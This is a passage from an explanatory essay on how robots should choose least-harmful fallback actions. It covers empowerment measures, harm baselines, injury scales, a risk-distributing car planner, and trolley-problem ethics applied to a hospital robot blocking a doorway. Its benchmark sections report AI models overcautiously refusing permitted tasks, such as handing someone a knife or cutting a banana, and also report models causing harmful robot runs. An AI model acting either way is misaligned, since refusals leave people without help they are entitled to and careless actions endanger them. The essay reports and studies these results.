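Suppose Person X could reach eight places in the next minute if the doorway were clear, but only two while the robot blocks it. X's empowerment falls from 3 bits to 1. The robot can calculate this without a list of harms, and Salge and Polani stress that it doesn't need to understand human language or conventions. Locking people up for their own protection, a danger that Salge illustrates with the film *I, Robot*, would also lower their empowerment.

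Measuring harm as lost empowerment can understate an injury to Person Y. Someone lying on the floor may be able to do almost nothing in the next minute, so even a severe injury would reduce their empowerment very little over that time. Designers would have to measure over a period long enough to include Y's recovery, which the robot would have to predict.

Researchers have raised several other objections:

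- The measure can miss a change in which options people have. If the robot blocked X's way to an exit and opened the way to a linen cupboard, the number of reachable places would be the same. Krakovna and colleagues make this objection about an agent's own empowerment, with a robot that replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase.
- An agent that maximises its own empowerment would also interfere with other people's irreversible actions, according to Krakovna and colleagues. Turner and colleagues add that the measure depends too much on how designers encode the available actions.
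- *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) argues that Salge and Polani's approach leaves out people's goals and the limits of their reasoning, and gives no way to combine the empowerment of several people. It proposes a measure based on a model of how people actually behave.
- Increasing one person's empowerment can reduce another's, the problem that gives *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) its title. Reversing would restore X's options and put Y's at risk.

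A robot that maximises people's empowerment doesn't need a baseline, because it can rank outcomes directly. But it might keep rearranging people's surroundings to give them more options, whether or not they wanted them. If designers ask it only to preserve the options people already have, they need a baseline again, and have to decide whether those options are the ones people had before the robot arrived or the ones they have now that it is in the way.

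### Choosing a baseline for a fallback

A robot that does nothing is still following a policy with effects. A halted cart can block a door, and a car that stops steering can leave the road. A designer who uses inaction as the baseline has decided not to count those effects as harm. That decision may be reasonable in some cases, but the mathematics doesn't require it.

The same baseline can be right in one emergency and wrong in another. After the Cruise crash in San Francisco, standing still was the right baseline, and compared with that, pulling over caused the dragging. Standing still is the wrong baseline in the hospital doorway, because the robot had already put X in danger by driving in. The blocked door counts as something the robot caused only if the designer starts the comparison before the robot entered, rather than at the alarm.

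People who think that causing harm is worse than allowing it have a moral reason to measure harm from the robot's present position. Others might measure it from what X was entitled to expect, which the law can help define. For example, California's guideline for hospital carts limits how much of a doorway they may block, so a designer could take a clear doorway as the baseline. Staying then scores 1.0 and reversing 0.4, the same as when the baseline is a world without the robot.

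The parties can also agree on a baseline in advance. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) does this for insurance of software agents. It compares each action with a null action, which the contract can specify. An action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities of what happens to something the contract names, such as a bank ledger or a customer database. The change counts only if the agent can't reverse it on its own within agreed limits of time and cost. This makes the comparison explicit, but it protects only what the contract names, and Person X is not a party to the contract.

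Makers have a reason to prefer standing still as the baseline for measuring harm, because a robot that stops could then never count as having harmed anyone. A hospital or regulator that accepts a maker's harm figures without asking about the baseline may therefore be accepting a decision that the robot should stay where it is, even in a doorway.

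## Weighing different harms and different people

The doorway calculations measure risk by multiplying the probability of an injury by its severity. The probability may be hard to estimate, but more data can improve the estimate. A severity score is partly a moral judgement, and so is the decision to add one person's risk to another's.

### How engineers grade injuries

Safety engineers usually sort injuries into ordered grades. ISO 26262, the car safety standard, has four: S0 is no injury, S1 is light or moderate injury, S2 is severe injury that people will probably survive, and S3 is injury that is fatal or that they may not survive. Crash researchers use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable). A person's worst injury sets their overall grade, so "MAIS3+" means they have at least one serious injury.

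These grades rank injuries but don't measure how much worse one is than the next. Engineers using ISO 26262 don't need that measurement, because they combine the severity grade with grades for how often people are exposed to the hazard and how easily they can control it, then look up in a table how strict the safety requirements have to be.

A robot choosing which of two people to put at risk needs to know how much worse one injury is than the other. In the doorway example, Person X's injury is five times as likely as Person Y's (10% against 2%), so reversing does less expected harm only if Y's injury is less than five times as bad as X's. With the invented scores of 10 for X and 20 for Y, Y's injury is twice as bad, so reversing does less expected harm. A program given only the severity classes, S2 for X and S3 for Y, could not make this comparison.

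Both scales also measure only physical injury. If the hospital robot backs towards Y and stops a hand's width away, the severity is zero, even if Y is terrified. It is also zero if the robot crushes Y's glasses or its camera streams pictures of Y lying on the floor. Hutler and colleagues would also count harm to people's dignity, and damage to objects that a group values for cultural or aesthetic reasons. They would not count mere inconvenience, such as a robot vacuum cleaner bumping into someone's toe, but a supermarket cleaning robot that knocks away an elderly person's walking stick may cause a serious injury.

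Once designers include these harms, they have to decide how to weigh them against each other, such as how many frightened patients are as bad as one broken wrist. If they instead ranked every physical injury above every fright, the robot would terrify a whole ward to spare one person a bruise. Hutler and colleagues think that society should settle some of these trade-offs, such as the one between facial recognition and privacy, through democratic institutions.

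### A catalogue of harms and a limit on responsibility

A robot can weigh only the harms it recognises, so Hutler and colleagues want designers to build a "harm ontology", an organised catalogue of the ways things can hurt people. One of the researchers is developing it as a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. Computer vision identifies the objects in a scene and their attributes, and the graph links each attribute to possible hazards. The software also identifies the people present and their vulnerabilities, then works out which hazards affect whom.

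This scheme treats danger as a relation between an object and a person, so the hospital robot's weight would be a greater hazard to Y, who is on the floor, than to a nurse who could step aside. Because the graph stores attributes instead of whole scenes, it could flag some combinations that nobody had listed. It would still miss the lamp cord caught around the pitcher if nobody had entered that kind of link.

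Designers also have to decide which harms the robot should act on. Hutler and colleagues call these harms the robot's "sphere of responsibility". The sphere depends on the robot's task, its abilities, and which effects are reasonably foreseeable. They suggest that a robot may have to stop a young child from swallowing a small object, but may not have to protect a competent adult from the results of their own risky behaviour. By "responsibility" they mean only that the robot must avoid these harms or refer them to a person, not that anyone could blame it.

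Even with a complete catalogue of harms, a robot would raise false alarms, because some damage, like a surgeon's incision, is part of the job. Hutler and colleagues want a surgical robot's role to permit the planned cut and nothing else, rather than have the robot weigh each cut against its benefit. A robot that weighed every cut might decide during the operation that an extra, unplanned one was also worthwhile.

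Permissions of this kind work only for harms that somebody has anticipated. Nobody has specified whether the hospital robot may reverse towards a person on the floor while delivering laundry. If it can't contact a nurse, it has to weigh the harms itself.

### A planner that distributes risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), from the Technical University of Munich, describes a weighing procedure for automated cars. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each one poses to every road user, and follows the path with the best score.

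Each risk is a collision probability p multiplied by a harm H between 0 and 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road users A and B, with masses m and speeds v, whose paths meet at angle α, the change for A is

Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α).

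If a 1,500 kg car at 30 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by 28.6 km/h and the car's by 1.4 km/h. Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to convert such changes into the probability of a MAIS3+ injury, meaning one that is at least serious, and used that probability as their measure of harm, H. A broken thigh bone and a death therefore count equally. This was partly deliberate, because the researchers did not want to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

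They also left out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender. Omitting personal characteristics conflicts with Hutler and colleagues' catalogue, which requires information about how vulnerable each person is. Both aims can be met if a planner uses age only to predict how badly a fall would hurt someone, and never to decide how much that person's injury matters. But a planner that ignores age will underestimate the risk to frail people.

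The planner scores the distribution of risk with four terms:

- **Total risk.** This is the average of everyone's risk, R.
- **Equality.** This is the average difference in risk between pairs of people.
- **The worst-off person.** This is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- **Responsibility.** This reduces the weight of a person's risk in the first term by a share r, between 0 and 1, if that person helped to create the danger.

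With n people and a weight w for each principle, the cost of a path is

w_B · (1/n) Σ (1 − rᵢ)Rᵢ + w_E · (average difference) + w_M · (greatest harm)^γ.

The researchers' own formula omits the division by n from the responsibility term. As written, with two road users and r = 0.6, it would reward the car for putting the responsible person at greater risk. The researchers say the planner should never do this, so the omission is probably a mistake.

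The planner also has a cap on acceptable risk, and it may choose a path above the cap only if it has no valid alternative. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the cap, for example, the car stays behind. When no valid path is left, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and minimises only the risk cost. The car can use this fallback without identifying what has gone wrong, but the fallback still depends on the estimates of p and H. Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a value for the cap. It can't be zero, because every drive carries some risk and the car would never move.

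### How the weights decide who bears the risk

Suppose a car with one passenger is overtaking a cyclist on a road with a wall along the other side. It can pass close to the cyclist, pass wide and nearer the wall, or pass close but slowly. The slow pass takes longer, so a collision is more likely but would do less harm. These figures are invented:

| Manoeuvre | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average risk | Difference | Greatest harm |
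|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.5 |
| Wide pass | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Slow, close pass | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.2 |

A planner that considered only total risk would choose the close pass, in which the cyclist bears five-sixths of the risk. One that considered only equality would choose the wide pass, which quadruples the passenger's risk. One that considered only the greatest harm would choose the slow pass, which doubles the cyclist's risk compared with the close pass but makes a serious injury less likely in a collision.

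Even when the three terms have equal weight, the result depends on γ. If γ is 1, the greatest harm is far larger than any of the risks, so the formula selects the slow pass. If γ is 10, the harm of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.001 and the formula selects the wide pass. Geisslinger and colleagues introduced γ to compensate for leaving probability out of the greatest-harm term, but here it also determines who is put in danger.

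The equality term can also make everyone worse off. Suppose the wide pass put both people at a risk of 0.009. That is worse for each of them than the close pass, but the planner would still choose it if the weight on equality were more than 1.5 times the weight on total risk.

### What the simulations showed

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner with equal weights through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some taken from recorded traffic and others built to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the risk to its own car, and with a standard planner that ignored risk.

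Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, both planners that considered risk lowered it for every group compared with the standard planner. The new planner put its own car at about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but it put other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much less risk. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in cars, because a collision injures them more.

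The results were weaker for collisions that happened in the simulations. The new planner and the selfish one did similar amounts of harm to people outside the car, which the researchers attribute to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The planner is designed to lower the risks this model calculates, so the lower calculated risks are weaker evidence than fewer injuries would have been.

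Geisslinger and colleagues did not test the responsibility term, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. Responsibility is the most disputable of the four principles. The woman dragged by the Cruise robotaxi had stepped onto the crossing against the signal, so the term could have reduced the weight given to her risk. The equality and worst-off terms would still have counted it in full. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a car can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

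They leave the choice of weights open. They want users to have some choice, but also all road users to agree on the settings. These aims can conflict, since a passenger who set the equality weight to zero would shift risk onto cyclists who had no say. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users, so designers can compare whose risk it minimises.

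### Winfield's robot and the two people it could not choose between

A robot that constantly recalculates the least harmful action can also fail by switching between actions. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, describes an example in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014). He and his colleagues built a robot with a "consequence engine", which simulates the robot and its surroundings as it moves and predicts how each possible action would affect the robot and anyone nearby.

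If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous to the person. It can therefore collide with someone to keep them from falling into a hole, much as Asimov's First Law would require.

The researchers tested the rule with a second robot in place of the person and a virtual hole whose location they gave to the first robot. On its own, the first robot steered around the hole to its goal. When the second robot headed for the hole, the first left its route and moved into the second robot's path, making it turn aside to avoid a collision. The first robot succeeded in every run.

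They then added a second stand-in, so that two "people" approached the hole at about the same time. They deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule. The results of 33 runs were:

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saved both | 3 | 9% |
| Saved one | 16 | 48% |
| Saved neither | 14 | 42% |

Videos showed that the robot had enough time to save one of them, but it sometimes set off towards one, detected the other, changed direction and reached neither in time.

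In total, the robot saved 22 of the 66 stand-ins. If it had picked one at random in each run and stuck with the choice, it would have saved at least 33, assuming there was always time to save one. When two options are about equally good, committing to either can matter more than choosing the better one. A designer could require a clear advantage before the robot changes course, much like the two thresholds in PROOF's gate. Without such a rule, the hospital robot might roll back and forth as its estimates changed, endangering Y while still blocking the door.

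In later work, published in 2018, Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst found that small changes could make such a robot competitive or aggressive. A robot can use the same predictions to protect someone or to work against them.

### Language models as judges of harm

The planner needs a number for every harm, but a language model can apply rules written in ordinary English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) studied how well such models judge whether an instruction to a robot is undesirable. Some questions in its ASIMOV benchmark come from photographs of homes and offices to which an image generator added a danger, such as a small child beside a robot. Others come from injury reports by about 100 American hospitals. A model's score is the share of its answers that match people's.

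The researchers also gave models a "constitution", a list of rules placed at the start of the prompt. A language model wrote these rules from imagined accidents, and another procedure merged them, leaving out duplicates and conflicting rules. A model could then amend a rule by inventing a case that broke it and rewriting the rule to cover that case. For example, the First Law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the model added that the robot should minimise harm. The amended rule allows the surgeon's incision, but the robot again needs a way to measure harm.

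With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the scores over the whole benchmark were:

| Rules given to the model | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| None | 83.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% |
| Asimov's Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% |
| A two-line "good person" rule, amended once | 88.8% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times (about 298,000 characters) | 87.7% |

The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because without a constitution the question was whether the instruction was undesirable, not whether it broke a rule. Sermanet and colleagues' headline figure of 84.3% is for the longest constitution, and averages the 87.7% with the result of a test in which they told the model to reverse its ideas of good and bad. In ordinary conditions, a two-line constitution did about as well as one with 128 lines.

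Live trials showed that a sensible rule can lead to a bad decision. A model given a camera feed and a constitution correctly allowed someone to cut a banana and objected to cutting a hand. In another trial, it objected to cutting the banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues consider the objection to cutting the banana a failure of common sense, and the egg a moral question on which people disagree.

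A robot choosing a fallback has to compare outcomes, which takes more than a yes-or-no judgement about whether an instruction is undesirable. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, came closer to testing this comparison with ASIMOV-2.0. In one scenario, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and the robot could alert her. The model has to name the likely injury, grade its severity, judge how the action would affect the risk, and grade the severity that would remain afterwards.

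GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the likely injury correctly 92.3% of the time on average, and recognised whether a risk was highly severe 88.7% of the time. The best models scored only 74% on judging the effect of an action and 66% on the severity afterwards. Choosing a fallback depends on these last two judgements. When the models watched videos instead of reading descriptions, accuracy at recognising risks fell by 40 percentage points for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude Opus 4.1.

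### Newer models in control of robot arms

Those models are now a year old, and researchers have since let newer ones control robots directly. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, gave six current models tasks such as moving a cup past a laptop. They counted a run as harmful if the robot caused harm or created a clear danger of it, for example by carrying a knife over someone's hand. Without added safeguards, the shares of harmful runs were:

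| Model | Simulated tasks (276 runs) | Physical robot (13 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9% | 2 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% | 2 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18% | 5 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10 of 13 |

GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 caused some of their harm through unsteady movement rather than bad choices. With 13 physical runs per model, small differences in the last column mean little. The measure also does not grade severity, so Claude Opus 5.5 dropping a phone into water counts the same as Gemini 4 Argon moving a knife above a hand.

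The better models could be too cautious around people. On the physical robot, none of the top four ever safely moved a cleaver around a person's hand or handed someone a small knife, and in many runs they did not begin the movement. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined such tasks. Handing over a knife, like the surgeon's incision, involves some acceptable danger, and refusing leaves the person without help.

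*Inspect Robots* (2026) tested how often six models refused four unsafe instructions. Four of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped doll. An injury scale would score that act zero, so these models seem to respond to something the engineers' grades leave out.

Google has built some of this judgement into a product. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. But the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. Under those terms, a hospital could not let the model decide what the robot in the doorway should do.

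### The doorway when causing harm counts for more

The hospital could instead give the robot a fixed rule. Here are four, applied to the original numbers:

| What the robot minimises | Stay | Reverse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected harm | 1.0 | 0.4 | Reverse |
| Difference between X's and Y's expected harm | 1.0 | 0.4 | Reverse |
| Worst possible injury | 10 | 20 | Stay |
| Expected harm, with harm the robot does counting three times harm it allows | 1.0 | 1.2 | Stay |

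The last rule is for designers who think that causing an injury is worse than failing to prevent one, and it multiplies any harm the robot causes. With a multiplier of 3, the weighted harm of reversing into Y is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The figure for staying is still 1.0, because the robot only allows X to come to harm. Staying becomes the better choice once the multiplier passes 2.5. With a multiplier of 3, reversing is better only if Y's injury is less than about 1.7 times as bad as X's, whereas without the multiplier the limit is five times.

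This calculation assumes that a robot blocking a fire exit allows the resulting injury rather than causing it. If the designers count the blockage as something the robot did, the multiplier applies to both options. The weighted harm is then 3.0 for staying and 1.2 for reversing, so the robot should reverse.

Hutler and colleagues propose a test that could help the hospital decide. Under their "Partnership Principle", people should give a task to a robot only if they reasonably believe it will keep to the obligations they would have if they did the task themselves. If the hospital would hold a porter responsible for leaving a laundry cart in a fire exit, it should count the robot's blockage as harm done.

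## What human moral dilemmas show and do not show about robots

The Partnership Principle compares a robot with a person doing the same job, so the hospital has to work out what a porter in the doorway would owe to Person X and Person Y. Since the 1960s, philosophers have studied such conflicts through invented emergencies, most famously runaway trolleys. These cases test the distinctions between doing harm and allowing it, and between intending harm and only foreseeing it.

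### The tram driver and the judge

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compared two people who can each save five others by causing one person's death. The driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two tracks, and the tram will kill either the five men working on one or the one man working on the other. A judge faces rioters who will kill five hostages unless he finds a culprit for a crime, and he can stop them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man but are appalled by the judge's option.

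The doctrine of double effect explains the difference by what each person intends. It holds that people may sometimes cause a harm they foresee, even when it would be wrong to intend that harm as a goal or as a means. If the man on the track survived by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver would not climb down and kill him with a crowbar. The judge's plan requires a death, so if the hanging failed, he would have to kill the condemned man some other way.

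Foot had once accepted this explanation but came to prefer another. People have a negative duty not to injure others and a positive duty to help them, and the negative duty is usually stricter. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do "the least injury he can". The judge would injure one person to help others, which is much harder to justify.

Foot used a hospital case to distinguish the two explanations. Doctors can save five patients by making a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth, whom they cannot move. The sixth patient's death would be an unintended side effect, yet she thought the doctors should not make the gas.

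On Foot's account, least harm is clearly the right rule only when the agent would inflict an injury whichever option it chose. If staying counts as injuring X and reversing counts as injuring Y, the robot should reverse, because 0.4 is less than 1.0. But if staying only counts as failing to help X, the doorway is more like the gas case, since Y can't move out of the way either. The comparison is imperfect because Foot's sixth patient is certain to die, while Y has a 2% risk of injury.

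In a reply to Foot in the same journal, Elizabeth Anscombe questioned whether numbers settle even the choice of whom to help. Suppose a doctor has a drug that could save five patients, or one patient who needs all of it. Anscombe argued that if the doctor gives it to the one, none of the five can claim they were owed the drug. She accepted that "because they are more" is a good reason to save the five, but denied that a doctor who acts on a different reason wrongs anybody. Designers who program a robot to add up everyone's risk when choosing an action are taking a side in this dispute.

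### Thomson's bystander

Judith Jarvis Thomson named the trolley problem in a 1976 paper. In it, Edward is driving a trolley, Frank is a passenger on one, and George is standing beside a heavy man he could push into a trolley's path. MIT OpenCourseWare asks students of the paper why Edward and Frank may turn their trolleys while George must let five people die.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the passenger with a bystander who can throw a switch beside the track. This created a difficulty for Foot. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody and only lets five people die, but one who throws the switch kills somebody. If killing one person is worse than letting five die, the bystander may not throw it. Thomson thought that he may. Her judgements in 1985 were:

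| Case | What the agent would do to save five people | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Steer the trolley towards one person | Yes |
| Bystander | Throw a switch that sends the trolley towards one person | Yes |
| Loop | Send the trolley onto a side track that leads back to the five, where one person's body will stop it | Yes |
| Footbridge | Push a heavy man in front of the trolley | No |
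| Transplant | Remove a healthy man's organs without his consent | No |
| Hospital gas | Release fumes that kill a patient in another room | No |

One way to tell whether a plan uses somebody as a means is to imagine that the person vanishes just before it starts. The surgeon's plan would then fail, but the bystander's would still work. A robot's planner could run this test by deleting a person from its model and recalculating. If it deleted Y, reversing would still clear the doorway, so the robot wouldn't be using Y. A car would fail the test if it swerved into a cyclist because the impact would slow it before it reached a crowd. The loop case suggests the test isn't a complete rule, because the plan there fails it and Thomson still thought turning the trolley was permissible.

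Her own explanation was that the bystander may redirect an existing threat from five people to one, as long as his method does not itself violate anyone's rights the way pushing a man off a bridge does.

This explanation gives no clear answer in the doorway case, because the threat to X can fairly be described in two ways. If the threat is the cart, reversing moves an existing threat from one person to another and lowers the risk. If the threat is the fire, reversing creates a new threat to Y from a heavy vehicle, as the fumes do in the hospital case. In addition, Thomson's exemption covers shifting a threat from more people to fewer, but here there is one person on each side.

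The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports that Frances Kamm defends the distinction between harming and failing to help with a trolley case that has five people on each track. She concludes that the bystander must not turn the trolley. If her judgement is right, a robot that finds two people at equal risk has some reason to leave the danger where it is. This supports leaving it there as a tie-breaker, which is a much weaker role than being the baseline for all harm.

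### Thomson changes her mind

In 2008, Thomson argued that the bystander must not turn the trolley after all. She added a third option, in which he turns it onto himself. Morality doesn't require him to do that, but she argued that if he isn't willing to sacrifice himself, he can't decently sacrifice a stranger. Even if he would have been willing, he still lacks the stranger's consent and is permitted to do nothing instead.

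Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, objects that being unable to regard oneself as entitled to do something is different from being forbidden to do it. Someone who would not accept even a blackened toenail to save five lives has a defect of character, but they should still save the five if they could do it by blackening somebody else's toenail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by William FitzPatrick, who argues that morality can't demand extreme self-sacrifice and that the reasons to limit the damage remain strong.

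Thomson's change of mind matters less for robots than for bystanders. As Shaver notes, she still held in 2008 that the driver must turn the trolley, even if he would not have turned it onto himself. A moving robot whose own weight is the danger resembles the driver more than the bystander. It may also have a version of the third option that sacrifices only property. If an empty robotaxi can hit a wall instead of a pedestrian, nobody would think doing so is optional.

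### Does the robot in the doorway do harm or allow it?

Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, argues that nobody can judge whether this distinction matters morally until it is clear what the distinction is. Philosophers have proposed several tests, and applying them to the doorway gives conflicting results. The tests below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the verdicts on the robot are inferences from them:

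| Test | Question about the doorway | What the robot does to X by staying |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's existence | Would X be unhurt if there were no robot? | Does harm |
| Alan Donagan's test | Would X still be hurt if the robot were switched off where it stands? | Allows harm |
| Foot's later account | Did the robot start the harmful sequence or keep it going, or did it only remove or fail to supply something that would have stopped it? | Allows harm, if the fire is the source of the danger |
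| Jonathan Bennett's test | Would most of the ways the robot could have behaved have spared X? | Does harm, if most available movements clear the door |
| Fiona Woollard's account | Is the clear exit something that belongs to X? | Does harm, if it is |

The first two tests match two of the baselines for measuring harm, a world with no robot and a robot that stays put. Philosophers have therefore faced the same problem as engineers, and they have found counterexamples to both tests. Suppose a new king refuses food to his younger brother, who starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived. The existence test implies that the king killed his brother, but most people would say the king let him die.

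Bennett's test depends on how one counts the possible ways of behaving. A robot whose only commands are "stay" and "reverse" has one way to spare X and one way not to, so neither counts as "most" and the test gives no answer. The test's critics also use a case in which dust will settle on a circuit and set off a bomb that will kill someone if Henry stays still. Nearly any movement would save the victim, so by Bennett's test Henry does harm by staying still, but intuitively he only allows the death.

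An agent may do harm, rather than merely allow it, by staying still. In another of Bennett's examples, someone finds himself sitting on another person's chest, and she will suffocate unless he moves. Most people would say that he kills her if he stays there. The robot is closer to this man than to Henry, because its own body is the obstacle. But X is not yet suffocating, and the fire is a separate source of danger. Some philosophers put cases like the robot's in a third category, preventing someone from being saved.

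A robot already in motion can do nothing and still cause harm rather than merely allow it. Thomson points out that the trolley driver could kill five people by "just sitting there, doing nothing". On Warren Quinn's account, a passenger also kills if she could stop a train before it hits somebody but lets it run because she wants to reach her destination, since the train is running on her behalf. By the same reasoning, if a company's car keeps driving to finish a trip and this leads to a collision, the company can't say it merely allowed the collision.

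### What follows from having caused the danger

The robot entered the doorway before it had to choose between X and Y, and the two decisions may need to be judged separately. Thomson imagines a surgeon whose five patients need new organs because he carelessly gave them the wrong drug. If he does nothing now, he will have killed them. She still thinks he may not cut up a healthy man to save them. Causing a danger does not give someone permission to inflict a new injury to remove it.

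This casts doubt on tripling the weight of X's risk on the grounds that the robot blocked the exit. Doing so treats an injury that results from the robot's earlier action as equivalent to one it would inflict now. But the surgeon would use his victim's body and would be certain to kill him, while the robot would not use Y's body and would not be certain to kill Y. The hospital also owes X more help than a stranger would, since its cart is in the way.

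A designer could represent this by giving X's risk a weight m between 1, the weight for harm the robot only allows, and 3, the weight for harm it inflicts. Staying then scores m × 1.0, and reversing scores 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The robot should reverse if m is greater than 1.2. With these numbers, a small extra responsibility for having blocked the door would change the decision.

### Dilemmas in which something is still owed

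Choosing the better option doesn't always cancel the claim of the person who loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* uses an example from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a concentration camp guard tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, he will kill both. She has a strong reason to choose, but an equally strong reason to save each child. Philosophers call a conflict like this symmetrical because the same moral rule supports both sides.

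Some philosophers think that genuine dilemmas are impossible because they lead to a contradiction. Let O(A) mean that somebody ought to do A. The argument has four steps:

1. In a dilemma, O(A) and O(B) are both true, but the person cannot do both.
2. If O(A) and O(B) are true, then O(A and B) is true.
3. If somebody ought to do something, they can do it.
4. The person can therefore do both A and B, which contradicts the first step.

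Bernard Williams, in *Ethical Consistency* (1965), rejected the second step. He argued that an unfulfilled obligation can survive the decision, and that regret is often reasonable even if the person chose well. Philosophers call what is left over a moral remainder or residue. Thomson makes a similar point about the bystander, who may be permitted to turn the trolley but still wrongs the man it kills.

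Ruth Barcan Marcus, in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), compared moral rules to a simple card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict when one player turns up a red ace and the other a black two, but they are not inconsistent, because on many deals both rules can be followed. She concluded that people have a further duty to arrange their lives and institutions so that moral rules conflict less often.

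Her conclusion applies well to engineering. California's guideline that a hospital cart should confirm its path is clear before entering a doorway prevents some conflicts that no rule for choosing between X and Y could resolve cleanly. Williams's point applies to what happens afterwards. A program that minimises a score has finished once it picks the lower number, but if the robot reverses and hurts Y, somebody still has to get Y medical help, report what happened and perhaps pay compensation. The robot can get help by calling a nurse, but the hospital and the maker have to do the rest, since a robot can't owe anyone an apology in the way a porter can.

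### People use defaults too

People in emergencies often follow rules that others wrote in advance. Doctors learn to avoid doing harm before they try to do good, and pilots learn to keep the aircraft flying before they navigate or use the radio. START, a triage method that Californian emergency workers developed in the 1980s, lets a rescuer sort an injured person in under a minute by checking breathing, circulation and the ability to follow simple commands. The rescuer doesn't have to compare the value of two lives or predict the outcome of every treatment.

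Like a robot's fallback, these rules trade accuracy for speed and can go wrong in a case their writers didn't foresee. People also disagree about what is least bad, as Foot and Anscombe did about the drug, so it would be unreasonable to demand that designers find a fallback nobody could object to. But a trained rescuer can notice an absurd result and stop following the rule, whereas a robot can do so only if its software detects the problem.

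A designer's position also differs from that of a person caught in an emergency. The porter makes one decision about two people. The designer sets a policy that many robots will follow, so risks that look small in one doorway become predictable numbers of injuries. Over 1,000 events identical to the doorway example, the expected results would be:

| Policy | People injured | Severity of each injury | Total severity |
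|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Always reverse | 20 | 20 | 400 |

If everybody in the hospital were equally likely to be in X's position or Y's, a policy of reversing would lower each person's expected harm, and each would have a reason to accept it. But if the people at doors were mostly staff and the people on the floor mostly frail patients, the policy would shift risk from one group to the other. A porter who decides once would not see this pattern, but a designer can look for it before the robots go into service.

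The law also judges the two differently. American courts have traditionally compared a person facing a sudden emergency they did not create with a reasonable person who has equally little time to think in the same emergency. A company that spent two years writing a fallback has a much weaker claim to that allowance. It can consult other people, test alternatives and change the policy after the first injury, so it is also more to blame if it does none of these.

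### The Moral Machine survey

One way to write a policy is to ask the public. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues did this on a very large scale in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). They asked visitors to their website whether a driverless car that could not avoid a fatal accident should stay on course or swerve. Each session had 13 such choices. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

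The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for staying on course over swerving was weak, so respondents gave little support to inaction as a default.

Countries fell into three broad groups, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The Eastern group, including Japan and several Islamic countries, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern group, including much of Latin America, had a weaker preference for sparing people over pets. A single worldwide policy based on the survey would therefore conflict with the preferences of many of the people it applied to.

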